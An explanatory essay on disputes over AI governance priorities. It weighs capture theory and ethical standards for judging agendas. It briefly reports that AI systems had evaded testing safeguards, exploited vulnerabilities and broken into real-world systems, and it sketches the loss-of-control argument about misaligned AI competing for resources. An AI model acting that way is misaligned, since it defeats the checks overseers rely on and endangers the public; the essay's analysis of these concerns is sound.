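# Telling agenda capture apart from legitimate reprioritization in AI governance

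## What is the dispute over priorities in AI governance?

AI governance consists of the laws, public bodies, technical standards, international meetings and company promises meant to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Most people who work on it agree that AI needs some governing, but they disagree about what should come first: preventing a catastrophe, stopping the harm AI already does to workers, benefit claimants and consumers, or making sure that a country has access to the technology and earns something from it. The priorities have shifted more than once since 2023, and people whose concerns lost ground have often alleged capture, meaning roughly that a more powerful group bent the agenda to its own purposes.

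### What AI governance consists of

Laws are the most binding part of AI governance, and the European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. Several governments also run institutes that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Britain and the United States renamed theirs in 2025, dropping the word "safety" from both names. Standards bodies work out technical details, such as what a test has to measure. Summits mostly end in declarations, which aren't legally binding but which officials can use to hold one another to account. Companies also make their own commitments. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier Safety Commitments, promising to explain how they would handle severe risks from frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

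These efforts build on one another. When political leaders and AI companies met in France in November 2026, the signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cited the Seoul commitments as groundwork, along with a G7 initiative begun in Hiroshima, a UN Security Council meeting and an appeal by heads of government two months earlier. They also promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

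Some AI companies have gone back on voluntary promises, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The story drew on a report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had seven outside reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The companies did worst on "existential safety", their preparation for systems that might escape human control. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, so it has a stake in that result, but the grades are based largely on public documents that anyone can check.

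Every body that governs AI has an agenda, a ranked set of problems to which it gives scarce time, money and space in its documents. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, governments, companies, academics and civil society shared two days (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never joined a discussion of AI before (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

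In November the UN and Barbados held a one-day special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the organisers expected about 150 participants, left out military uses of AI and gave one roundtable to access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. Low-income countries are also short of expertise. Before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, which deal with emergencies such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six. Most low-income countries must therefore have none, and their governments have to choose what to build first.

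Under limits like these, one concern can displace another, meaning that the second loses attention or resources because the first gained them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the dispute among researchers as a struggle over how to share out attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding.

### The competing concerns

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction, through misuse, accident or loss of control. An example of misuse is terrorists using a model to help them make a biological weapon. Loss of control takes more explaining, and *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out the usual argument that it could happen. As AI systems become more capable, they will be better able to pursue long-term goals without human supervision. Training does not reliably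 give a system the goal its makers intended, and researchers have already documented examples of this. More resources usually help a system reach its goal, whatever the goal is, so a capable system with a somewhat wrong goal may end up competing with people for resources.

Those who put this risk first want, among other things, compulsory testing of models before release. In September 2026, the leaders of Norway, Finland and some twenty other signatories asked companies for such testing in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They also wanted independent evaluators to have enough access to judge the risks. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the call.

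Present harms are harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, privacy loss and job loss. In 2023, Amnesty International UK pointed to a common pattern in which a state introduces an AI system as a technical fix for a social problem, often with the real aim of cutting costs, and the burden falls on people whom policy already treats harshly. One remedy is the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which an organisation examines whose rights an AI system could infringe and how. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, puts tools for such assessments first in its alternative to a focus on superintelligence. It calls for a method that is explicit about its limits and draws on a wide range of people.

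Arguments for development and access start from the worry that a country will miss the benefits of AI. Developing countries hope that AI will let them skip stages of technology, according to The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026). To do that they need computing power, trained people and models that work in their languages. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at Bridgetown proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. In richer countries, the argument for development is more often a demand for lighter rules. The European Union spent the autumn of 2026 negotiating the Digital Omnibus, which its backers present as a "simplification" of the EU's digital rules that will make Europe more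 competitive.

The three concerns overlap a good deal. A UN scientific panel found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a country that gains the means to test models in its own languages gains both access and safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that "AI safety" should cover any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is bias or a pandemic, and that funders and officials should judge each project on its merits. They think the definition matters because whoever sets it affects which researchers count as experts and who gets to advise politicians.

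### The constituencies

A constituency here is a group with shared concerns about AI that tries to shape the agenda. The constituency focused on catastrophic risk grew out of the work of writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. Loi and colleagues report that one of its funders, Open Philanthropy, directed $336 million to safety research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Critics also point to policy fellows in Washington, whom Politico reported on, as a sign that such money bought influence over government.

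A second constituency is rights and labour groups, including trade unions, digital rights campaigners and research bodies such as the AI Now Institute. Many make what Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the distraction argument, that focusing on unlikely disasters takes talent, funding and attention away from harms that are happening now, mostly to marginalised people. The usual complaint against these groups is that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to act on.

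Researchers in the two camps seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same category. That figure overstates the separation, because they sorted authors by keywords and about half of those with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,555 papers on their engagement with the other field, and 95.4% fell into the class they call disengagement. Much of this may be ordinary specialisation, since a paper on a technical problem may have no reason to mention the other camp. Only 32 papers counted as outright attempts to discredit the other side, so the dispute is much more heated in public than in the journals.

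Security officials worry about attacks, weapons and rival states, so their views on misuse are close to those of the catastrophic-risk camp. They also want their own country to lead in AI, and these aims can conflict. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey in which a majority of the national security experts who answered put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and the respondents included former officials and retired officers, so it is weak evidence of what serving agencies want. The AI Now Institute sees the alliance between the security and catastrophic-risk camps as harmful in itself. Its researchers argue that talk of an arms race and of existential risk has helped justify deploying untested military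 systems faster.

AI companies sell the technology, and several of their leaders also warn about it. At Bridgetown, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways outpacing safety, but also that it needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. Companies also have access to policymakers that most campaigners lack. *At Ireland's AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (Carolan, 2026) describes an invitation-only event in Dublin where Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had prominent speaking slots in front of at least three European Commissioners, while Ireland was chairing the final talks on the Digital Omnibus.

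Governments are the hardest to assign to a side. Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, had signed the appeal for control of frontier models only weeks before the Dublin event. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants every country to be able to build and use AI on its own terms, but also wants a "kill switch" that would let a small state cut off a foreign model in an emergency. Political allegiance does not reliably predict people's positions either. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, while many others on the left dismiss such alarm as hype that helps the industry, as Phillips (2026) observed in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*.

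### Accusations in both directions

In February 2025 France hosted the third international AI summit. The first two, at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, had given catastrophic risk a prominent place. The Paris declaration gave much more room to inclusion and sustainability, and people who worried about catastrophe were furious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. One called the outcome a betrayal of the earlier summits. Another complained that the text had sidelined loss of control and the danger of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Britain refused to sign, and a government spokesman said the declaration did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

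The opposite accusation is older. Just before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, more than 100 organisations wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling it a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data coordinated the letter, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023). The signatories said that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI while a few corporations sought to shape the rules. UNI Global Union quotes their objection to a "closed-door event" focused on remote existential risks from systems those corporations had built.

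These complaints rest on different evidence. The Paris critics mostly pointed to what the text said and left out. This shows that priorities changed, but not who changed them or whether they had good reasons. The Bletchley letter argued that companies benefited, and that they had influence because they were in the room while unions were not. Even so, a guest list does not show that the companies chose the topic or that it was a bad choice.

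The accusation against catastrophic-risk advocates persists. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and a leading critic of the industry, argued in October 2026 that executives advertise their products as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to escape liability under existing law. "What is actually happening is regulatory capture," she said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, draws a finer distinction between real safety concerns and extinction claims that she considers unsubstantiated, and wants to handle the real concerns with established risk-assessment methods.

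By the time Gebru spoke, the agenda was shifting back towards catastrophic risk. The heads of government who signed the September appeal said they were responding to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and broken into real-world systems. This suggests learning, with governments changing their minds because of events. But the signatories also cited warnings from "leading scientists and executives" and left companies to develop the safety protocols, which is roughly what Gebru's account would predict. Their demand for independent evaluation fits that account less well. Since both readings start from the same document and the same few weeks of news, what evidence would distinguish capture from learning?

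## What is agenda capture, and how does it differ from influence and honest change?

It is hard to look for evidence of capture without first defining it. The term and its most careful definitions come from the study of regulators and the industries they oversee, but those definitions need some changes to fit a coalition or a summit.

### How an industry captures a regulator

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Many economists had previously assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. A rule that keeps rivals out is often worth more to an industry than cash from the state, because cash would attract new firms that take a share of it. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new trunk airline start since 1938.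 Industries can win such favours because a few firms each gain a lot, while each voter loses too little to bother finding out.

Stigler's own evidence was weak. In the early 1930s, American states tended to set lower weight limits for trucks where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed most with trucks. Stigler took this as a sign of the railways' political strength. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, offer another explanation, which is that long rail hauls are typical of thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it, but almost any rule benefits somebody.

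*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines regulatory capture more strictly, as the repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest to the interest of the regulated industry, by that industry's intent and action. The book uses "industry" as shorthand, and says that a labour union could also capture a regulator, as could activists who value safety more than the public does. The charge of capture against catastrophic-risk advocates therefore makes sense under this definition, even for those who have nothing to sell.

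Because the definition of capture refers to the public interest, anyone who alleges capture has to say what the regulator should have done instead, in enough detail that someone else could show the account is wrong. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between rival accounts of the public interest, such as what majorities repeatedly vote for or what a welfare calculation recommends. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket starting from the laws that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. This is practical, but it only works where there is a reasonably clear law.

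The diversion must also be consistent or repeated, so one decision that pleases an industry is not enough. The industry must also have knowingly pushed for it. Without that condition, capture would include lucky accidents, officials' mistakes and good rules that happen to suit some firms.

In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which left less room for new stations. Scholars long treated this as a classic case of capture by existing broadcasters. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the historical record and found essentially no evidence of capture. Listeners and manufacturers had also supported the decision. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, Wallach adds that engineers were worried about interference and that the broadcasters themselves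 were split, with some among the strongest supporters of a wider band.

### Degrees and kinds of capture

Capture comes in degrees. Suppose a rule brings benefits worth 100 and costs 60, so the public gains 40. If an industry bends the rule and the public loses 25 as a result, Carpenter and Moss call the capture weak, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. If the public loses 50, the capture is strong, and the public would do better to scrap or replace the rule. In general, capture is strong when B − K − C < η, where B is the rule's benefits, K is its costs, C is the loss due to capture, and η is the smallest net benefit that makes a rule worth having, which is zero in this example.

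The strength of capture here depends on the damage it does, not on how much control the industry has. An industry could shape a rule entirely for its own benefit, and the capture would still be weak if the rule did more good than harm. (Carpenter's ProMarket article instead uses "strong" for policy that industry effectively writes.) Similarly, a coalition that gives half its meetings to a rich partner's concerns may still be much better than no coalition, so proof of capture would not be enough reason to leave.

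Stigler described industries that wanted regulation, but Carpenter and Moss think firms now more often want less of it. They use the term corrosive capture for cases in which firms get rules weakened, or enforced less strictly, against the law's intent or the public interest. One example they suspect is the decision by two US banking agencies, in the 1990s and early 2000s, that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised. Because firms may seek either more regulation or less, an AI company's position on regulation is not good evidence of capture. A company may support strict licensing to keep out rivals, or oppose it to be left alone.

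*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) describes a subtler form of capture, cultural capture, in which regulators can come to think like the people they regulate without any bribe or promise of a job. People tend to adopt the views of those they see as part of their own group, those they look up to and those they know socially. A bank regulator may trust a bank's lawyer because they went to the same law school, or because the lawyer earns several times as much. In one experiment that Kwak cites, players whom researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz got better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were effectively random. Such experiments show that status affects how people treat one another, but they can't show that it changed any banking rule.

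Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, says the hard part was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology", where regulators act on their own view of the world. He also accepts that some of what he describes may not be capture in the strict sense. Banks' case for lighter rules before the financial crisis of 2007–2009 was often a plausible reading of the public interest, and a bad outcome does not prove that a policy was unreasonable when officials chose it. Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard as any other kind, so it counts only if firms set out to shape opinion for private gain and this harmed the public.

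Wallach thinks the book uses the word "capture" inconsistently. Its definition is so demanding that the editors admit the proof is incomplete even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, perhaps the best case. Yet other chapters apply the word to influences that are much harder to prove. He also worries that in politics, people who call an agency captured no longer have to explain why its policy is bad, because they can dismiss anyone who defends the policy as a tool of special interests.

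### From a regulator to a coalition

Agenda capture occurs when a body's agenda shifts from its justified priorities to those of a stronger partner because of the partner's power, not because of reasons the body would accept on their merits. The body might be a summit, a standards committee, a public institute or a coalition of campaign groups, and the partner might be a company, a government or a foundation.

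A regulator normally has a statute defining its job, but many AI governance bodies have only a founding statement or last year's declaration, which the next host or chair can rewrite. People who allege capture therefore have to argue for what the body's priorities should have been, rather than simply point to the law.

Coalition partners have also usually chosen one another, whereas a regulator and its industry are stuck with each other. A new partner brings money, votes or access to government and expects something in return. Members who knowingly accepted that bargain can't fairly call every later concession capture. But a partner that joined by choice can also threaten to leave. According to *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963), a threat gives someone power only if the other side understands what the threatener wants, believes the threat, and cares more about what it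 stands to lose than about what it would give up by complying. A coalition with ten funders can probably ignore one funder's threat to leave, even though the same threat would end a coalition with a single funder.

The biggest change from regulatory capture is that agenda capture doesn't require bad intent. In regulatory capture, the captor knowingly pushes policy away from the public interest. But a foundation that fears human extinction, or a ministry that wants computing power for its universities, probably believes that its priority is the right one, so a definition that required bad faith would almost never apply. Agenda capture is therefore defined by what made the body change, whatever the partner's motives. The diversion also doesn't have to be repeated, since a single decision about a five-year programme can commit most of a small body's money. Both changes make agenda capture easier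 to allege than regulatory capture, so it is important to be strict about the cause.

Bachrach and Baratz distinguish power, authority and influence, though they use some of these words in unusual ways. In their terms, you respond to power if you comply because you fear losing something, and to authority if you comply because the demand makes sense in terms of your own values. Influence works without threats or reasons, as when people go along with those they most respect. Agenda capture can work through power or influence in these senses, because a body that follows a partner out of fear or awe has not weighed the reasons for the change. One test is whether the body would have made the same change if a small, poor partner had presented the same case.

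Legitimate reprioritization is a change of priorities that can be justified by new evidence, better arguments or a fair decision by those entitled to decide. A fair decision requires at least that the people making it know what they are choosing, follow rules they had already accepted and can refuse without punishment. Members of a coalition can fairly choose a priority that turns out to be a mistake, and those who opposed it can criticize the choice without alleging capture.

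Some changes fit neither definition. A funder might use its money to push a body into working on the problem that is most urgent on the evidence. This isn't agenda capture, because the agenda has moved towards its justified priorities. But the body didn't change because of the evidence, and it will be just as easy to push next time, when the funder may be wrong.

### Lobbying, bargaining and other things that look like capture

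Lobbying is any attempt to sway a decision, and much of it gives officials information they need. Moss and Carpenter report that Nolan McCarty used a formal model to show that a regulator of a complex industry may seem to favour firms even while serving the public, because it depends on them for specialised knowledge. AI companies know things about their own models that outsiders don't. Governments that want to test those models will have to talk to the companies often, so frequent contact is weak evidence of capture.

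Heavy influence is also weaker evidence of capture than it looks. Susan Webb Yackee studied rules that the US Department of Transportation made between 2002 and 2005, and inferred capture where an industry had participated disproportionately and consistently got its way. Wallach objects that her data would look the same if the businesses had persuaded the department on the merits.

Bargaining changes priorities without changing anyone's mind. One group may agree to support testing for biological weapons risk if another supports audits for discrimination. Each gets part of what it wants, and neither has captured the other as long as both could have said no. The agreement starts to look more like an order if one group would have to close without the other's money and so can't easily refuse.

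Philip Selznick developed the idea of co-optation in a 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency that built dams and supported farming. The book inspired scholars to study organisations as sites of political struggle between interest groups, according to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021). In co-optation, an organisation that feels threatened brings possible opponents into its own ranks, and it may give up very little control. A summit that gave trade unions two seats but no say over the declaration would be co-opting them, and its agenda would stay much the same. But the people brought in may gain real control. The Tennessee Valley Authority won the support of established local farm interests, which then shaped its farm programme. *Missing in Action* (2015) notes Selznick's concern with how interest groups deflect an organisation's goals. Co-optation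 can therefore turn into capture, even when the organisation began it to protect itself.

Mission drift can happen without a powerful partner. A testing institute might slowly come to spend most of its time on cyberattack tests because they are the easiest to score. Its agenda would then have moved away from its purpose without anyone taking it over.

Power can also keep a subject off the agenda. Bachrach and Baratz (1962) made this point in *Two Faces of Power* against researchers who studied only open disputes. They later used the term nondecision-making for limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. The reference article *Nondecision Making* describes how a weaker party may drop a demand without being told to, because it expects punishment. A union, for example, might withdraw a proposal on layoffs before the main sponsor has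 seen it. Keeping a subject off the agenda can be a way of capturing it, but can also protect an agenda that has been the same for years. In that case, the agenda may not have been diverted, even if the exclusion was unfair.

### Four hard cases

If a newly elected government tells a public AI institute to spend less on catastrophic risk and more on helping local firms, this is normally legitimate reprioritization, because the government is entitled to set the institute's mandate. Carpenter and Moss say that deregulation through channels voters have approved is less likely to be capture than deregulation a regulator starts on its own. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer's research on US mine safety supports this distinction. They found that enforcement changed with political leadership and public concern about accidents, which they see as "electorally sanctioned pro-business government" rather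 than an industry giving its regulator orders.

An election is not a complete defence, though. Legislatures can be captured too, and Carpenter and Moss note that Stigler's own examples were mostly legislation. If a company drafted the new mandate in return for campaign money, the case would look much more like capture. The government also has the right to decide only for its own institutions. If it forced other countries to drop catastrophic risk from a shared programme by threatening to cut off their chip supply, its own voters' approval would not make those countries' decision fair.

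In the second case, a large new member joins a coalition, and the members then vote for a new priority. Bachrach and Baratz discuss a similar case, in which a court orders a town in the American South to desegregate. They count some white residents as responding to authority because these residents reject the court's reasons but accept its right to decide. Members who lose a vote can be in the same position. If they accepted the voting rules beforehand and the newcomer changed the result only by voting, the change is legitimate, even if they think it foolish.

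But perhaps the newcomer had only one vote out of thirty, and ten older members switched sides after it joined. If its arguments persuaded them, that is legitimate too. If it pays half the budget and had hinted that it might leave, they may have switched only because of that threat. The minutes would be the same either way, so judging this case requires some knowledge of why members voted as they did, not just whether they followed the correct procedure.

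The third case is a funder whose condition produces a change that the staff already wanted. In another example from Bachrach and Baratz, an armed sentry orders a man to halt, and he does. If the man is a trained soldier who always obeys sentries on principle, the gun made no difference, even though the sentry appears to have exercised power. Similarly, a grant that requires an institute to study bias has not captured an institute that was about to study bias anyway. Some funders only ask for what they expect a grantee to accept, so counting the conditions that grantees met would greatly exaggerate those funders' power.

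It matters who wanted the change, however. If the staff wanted it but the board, which had the right to decide, agreed only because of the money, the funder exercised power over the board. Whether this was agenda capture depends on whether the old priorities were the justified ones. The staff may also have come to want the change because they knew what the funder liked. Sometimes the grant and the staff's own wishes would each have been enough to bring about the change. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning that they have more causes than they need, and the same must often be true of grants.

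In the last case, an institute grows quickly and hires mostly from one field, because that is where it finds people with the right skills. Three years later its priorities are that field's priorities, though nobody planned it. This can't be regulatory capture, which requires intent. Kwak mentions the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose recruits probably arrive with strong views about protecting the environment, because people who care about a subject naturally apply for jobs in it. Some critics nevertheless say that environmental groups have captured the agency.

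Agenda capture is harder to rule out because it doesn't require intent. In a passage that the online course provider FutureLearn quotes, Bachrach and Baratz say a group has power if it creates barriers to the public airing of conflicts, whether "consciously or unconsciously". Suppose a rich partner pays for the only programme that trains people for jobs at an AI governance institute. The partner may just want to help students, but its funding still determines who gets hired and, in time, what the institute works on. If that moves the institute away from its justified priorities, and an institute with a broader staff would not have accepted the change on its merits, this is unplanned agenda capture. If the priorities shifted only because the field had more good applicants, it is mission drift. If they shifted because the new staff brought better arguments, the institute learned by hiring them.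 The new staff would sincerely defend their priorities in all three cases, so we can't use their sincerity to distinguish between them.

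## By what standard can a set of priorities be called right or wrong?

Agenda capture means diverting an agenda from its justified priorities, so anyone who alleges it has to say what those priorities were. Suppose a summit replaces a session on loss of control with one on access to computing power. People who think extinction is the most urgent problem will think the agenda got worse, while people who think the summit had neglected poor countries will think it improved. The two groups could agree about every payment and threat behind the change and still disagree about whether it was capture.

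Carpenter and Moss left open whether the public interest is what majorities repeatedly choose or what a welfare calculation recommends. "Repeatedly" excludes passing moods. Carpenter and Moss link this idea to James Madison, who contrasted factions with the "permanent and aggregate interests of the community". A welfare calculation would roughly favour the policy whose benefits most exceed its costs. Either account must be specific enough for opponents to prove it wrong. "The agenda should serve humanity" is too vague, because almost any agenda is compatible with it. If the claim were instead that "a third of the staff should work on risks that could kill a million people", opponents could argue with the fraction and count the staff.

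Democracy Journal (2015) argues that disagreement about the public interest doesn't make it pointless to accuse someone of diverting policy from it, because such disagreement shows little more than that we live in a democracy. Defining the public interest for a regulator is no harder than defining it in any other political debate. In AI governance, people mostly appeal to one of five standards: how much harm an agenda prevents, whether it respects rights and justice, whether it has a democratic mandate, whether the procedure behind it was fair, and whether it keeps to the body's founding purpose.

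### Preventing the most harm

The simplest standard is to work on whatever prevents the most expected harm, meaning the harm of each outcome multiplied by its probability. Money and staff are scarce, and it seems arbitrary to leave a larger harm in place because of the category it belongs to.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, showing them one another's anonymous reasons along the way. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. Even with practical countermeasures, they gave five risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These included inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm, so this standard does not automatically favour the usual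 list of catastrophic risks.

A catastrophe in the study could be a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy, so 21.5% is not the chance of a million deaths. The ratings also measure how bad each risk is, but a body setting priorities needs to know how much its own work would reduce the risk.

The standard is much more demanding if it includes future people. Nick Bostrom has suggested, as a rule of thumb, that anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which means extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue more broadly that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. According to Thornley's *Summary* of their paper, if humanity has a 0.1% chance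 of lasting a billion years with ten billion lives in each century, we should expect at least 10<sup>14</sup> future lives. If we include the possibility of space settlement and digital minds, Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10<sup>24</sup>. They estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk of extinction in the next hundred years by about 1 in 2.2 million. With 10<sup>24</sup> future lives at stake, each $100 would save around 200 million lives in expectation, compared with about 0.025 lives per $100 for the best charities working on near-term problems.

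Almost all of that advantage comes from the larger population estimate. With 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, the same spending saves about 0.018 lives per $100, slightly fewer than the near-term charities save. So the argument depends heavily on how likely humanity is to settle space or create digital minds.

Many people also find it fanatical to chase a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Thornley's example is spending $1 billion for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe when the money could almost certainly help many people. Greaves and MacAskill reply that rejecting all such gambles has implausible consequences too, and that the probabilities may not be small enough to raise the problem. The experts' answers to Saeri and colleagues give some support to the second point. But even if the risk is large, a single institute may reduce it only very slightly.

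Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, suggests that the longtermist argument holds for fewer decisions than many supporters suppose. But Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, think it may be more robust for institutions than for individuals, which would make it more relevant to public agendas than to private donations.

Even people who care mostly about the far future need not always put preventing extinction first. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable by entrenching authoritarian control. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without this government and 95 with it. Bostrom's rule would still favor the government. The paper concludes that longtermists should also try to improve values, institutions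 and the distribution of power, so they could have their own reasons to support wider access to AI.

### Rights and the worst off

*A Case Against Strong Longtermism* opens with the philosopher Karl Popper's warning against letting dreams of a beautiful world distract us from "the claims of men who suffer here and now". The best argument for this view goes back to John Rawls. I may reasonably accept a painful operation today to be healthier next year, because I get the benefit. It does not follow that society may impose a loss on one person to benefit others, since the person who loses gets nothing back. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, uses this argument against health services that aim only to maximise total health. It applies just as well when a faulty algorithm cuts a claimant off from welfare benefits, because small conveniences for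 a million other users do not justify leaving that person without food.

This standard usually gives extra weight to people who are badly off, and often to victims we can identify. But people who would die in a catastrophe have rights too, and their deaths would be just as bad even though we can't name them in advance. If identifiable victims always came first, a government would never build a flood barrier while anyone was still waiting for compensation from the last flood.

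Supporters can answer this by comparing individuals' claims, considering how bad the harm would be for each person and how likely it is. If a disaster has a 1% chance of killing each of us, each of us has a serious complaint against a government that ignores it. If the chance is one in a billion, the claimant who can't buy food has the stronger complaint. Rights can therefore support work on catastrophic risk when the danger to people now alive is substantial. They give much less support to work whose main benefit is that more people will exist in the distant future, because nobody is wronged by never being born.

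### A democratic mandate

Informed people disagree about which priorities are right, so perhaps the public should decide. On this standard, priorities are right if they follow from a statute, an election or settled public opinion. A practical advantage is that courts already check whether officials follow the law. The standard also stops critics from treating every bad policy as capture. Carpenter notes in ProMarket that a regulation whose costs exceed its benefits may be unwise, but this alone doesn't make it capture.

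But elections are an imprecise way to choose an agenda. Staszewski (2012) argues that they don't hold officials to account for specific policy decisions and almost certainly never will. A voter who chooses a party for its tax plans hasn't expressed a view on how many people should test AI models for deception. Control by an elected leader isn't enough either. Bressman (2003), in *Beyond Accountability*, criticises the idea that presidential control makes American agencies legitimate, since this overlooks the danger that they will act arbitrarily. Surveys could provide some of the missing information about what the public wants, but people's answers about AI depend a good deal on how the question is asked.

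A mandate limits an institution's priorities even when it doesn't settle the details. If a law tells an institute to protect the public from dangerous models, the institute has some freedom to choose which dangers to study, but it can't switch to promoting AI companies' products. Officials can earn more trust within those limits by explaining their choices and consulting people between elections. The larger difficulty is that an AI system one country approves may affect foreigners and future generations, who have no vote there.

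### Fair procedure

Health services have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They must decide whether to help the sickest patients or produce the most health overall, and theories of justice are often too abstract to settle the matter. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, propose four conditions for making such decisions fairly. Decision makers must publish their reasons, and the people affected must be able to agree that those reasons are relevant. Decision makers must also be willing to revise a decision when new evidence or arguments emerge, and someone must enforce the other three conditions. The framework influenced NICE, the British body that recommends which treatments the National Health Service should fund.

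The framework is attractive because people who lose can still accept the result. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, which applies the framework to a Ugandan hospital, explains that relevant reasons are those that "fair-minded" people could accept, meaning people who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to one another. In AI governance, "this risk has grown" would qualify, but "our sponsor dislikes this topic" would not. "We will have to close unless we please our sponsor" is harder to classify, because even members who resent the sponsor may consider the body's survival relevant.

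Badano worries mainly that "relevance" admits too many considerations. NICE has considered the severity of a disease, innovation, disadvantage and several other factors alongside cost-effectiveness. When these conflict and there is no rule for weighing them, officials rely on intuitions they can't fully explain to anyone else. Vested interests can then influence the decision unnoticed. An AI institute could likewise publish ten sensible considerations and conclude that, on balance, they favour what its sponsor already wanted.

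One reply is that a published record makes such favouritism easier to spot over time. If a body puts innovation ahead of safety whenever its sponsor benefits, and only then, outsiders can challenge the pattern. But this doesn't help much with a single decision, or with a body too new to have a record.

It also matters who takes part. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) cites research finding that different groups identify and rate AI risks quite differently, so a procedure could follow all its rules and still give a result that depends on who was invited. Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that democracy should ideally include everyone whose interests a decision might affect.

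### Founding purposes and promises

People give money, take jobs and sign agreements because of an organization's stated purpose. If a charity raises money to prevent AI catastrophes and spends it on computer lessons, its donors have grounds for complaint even if the lessons do more good. Members of a coalition have similar grounds if they made concessions in return for a promise that their partners then break.

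The obvious objection is that founders can be wrong and may have excluded most of the people their decisions affect. A purpose can also be vague. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the US AI Safety Institute's stated purpose was to advance "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". That wording doesn't limit the institute to catastrophes. Yet they also find that people in the field often speak and act as if AI safety were mainly about catastrophic risks from future systems, whatever their official definitions say. A critic who accuses such a body of abandoning its purpose should therefore say whether they mean the written purpose or the one that staff and supporters had in mind.

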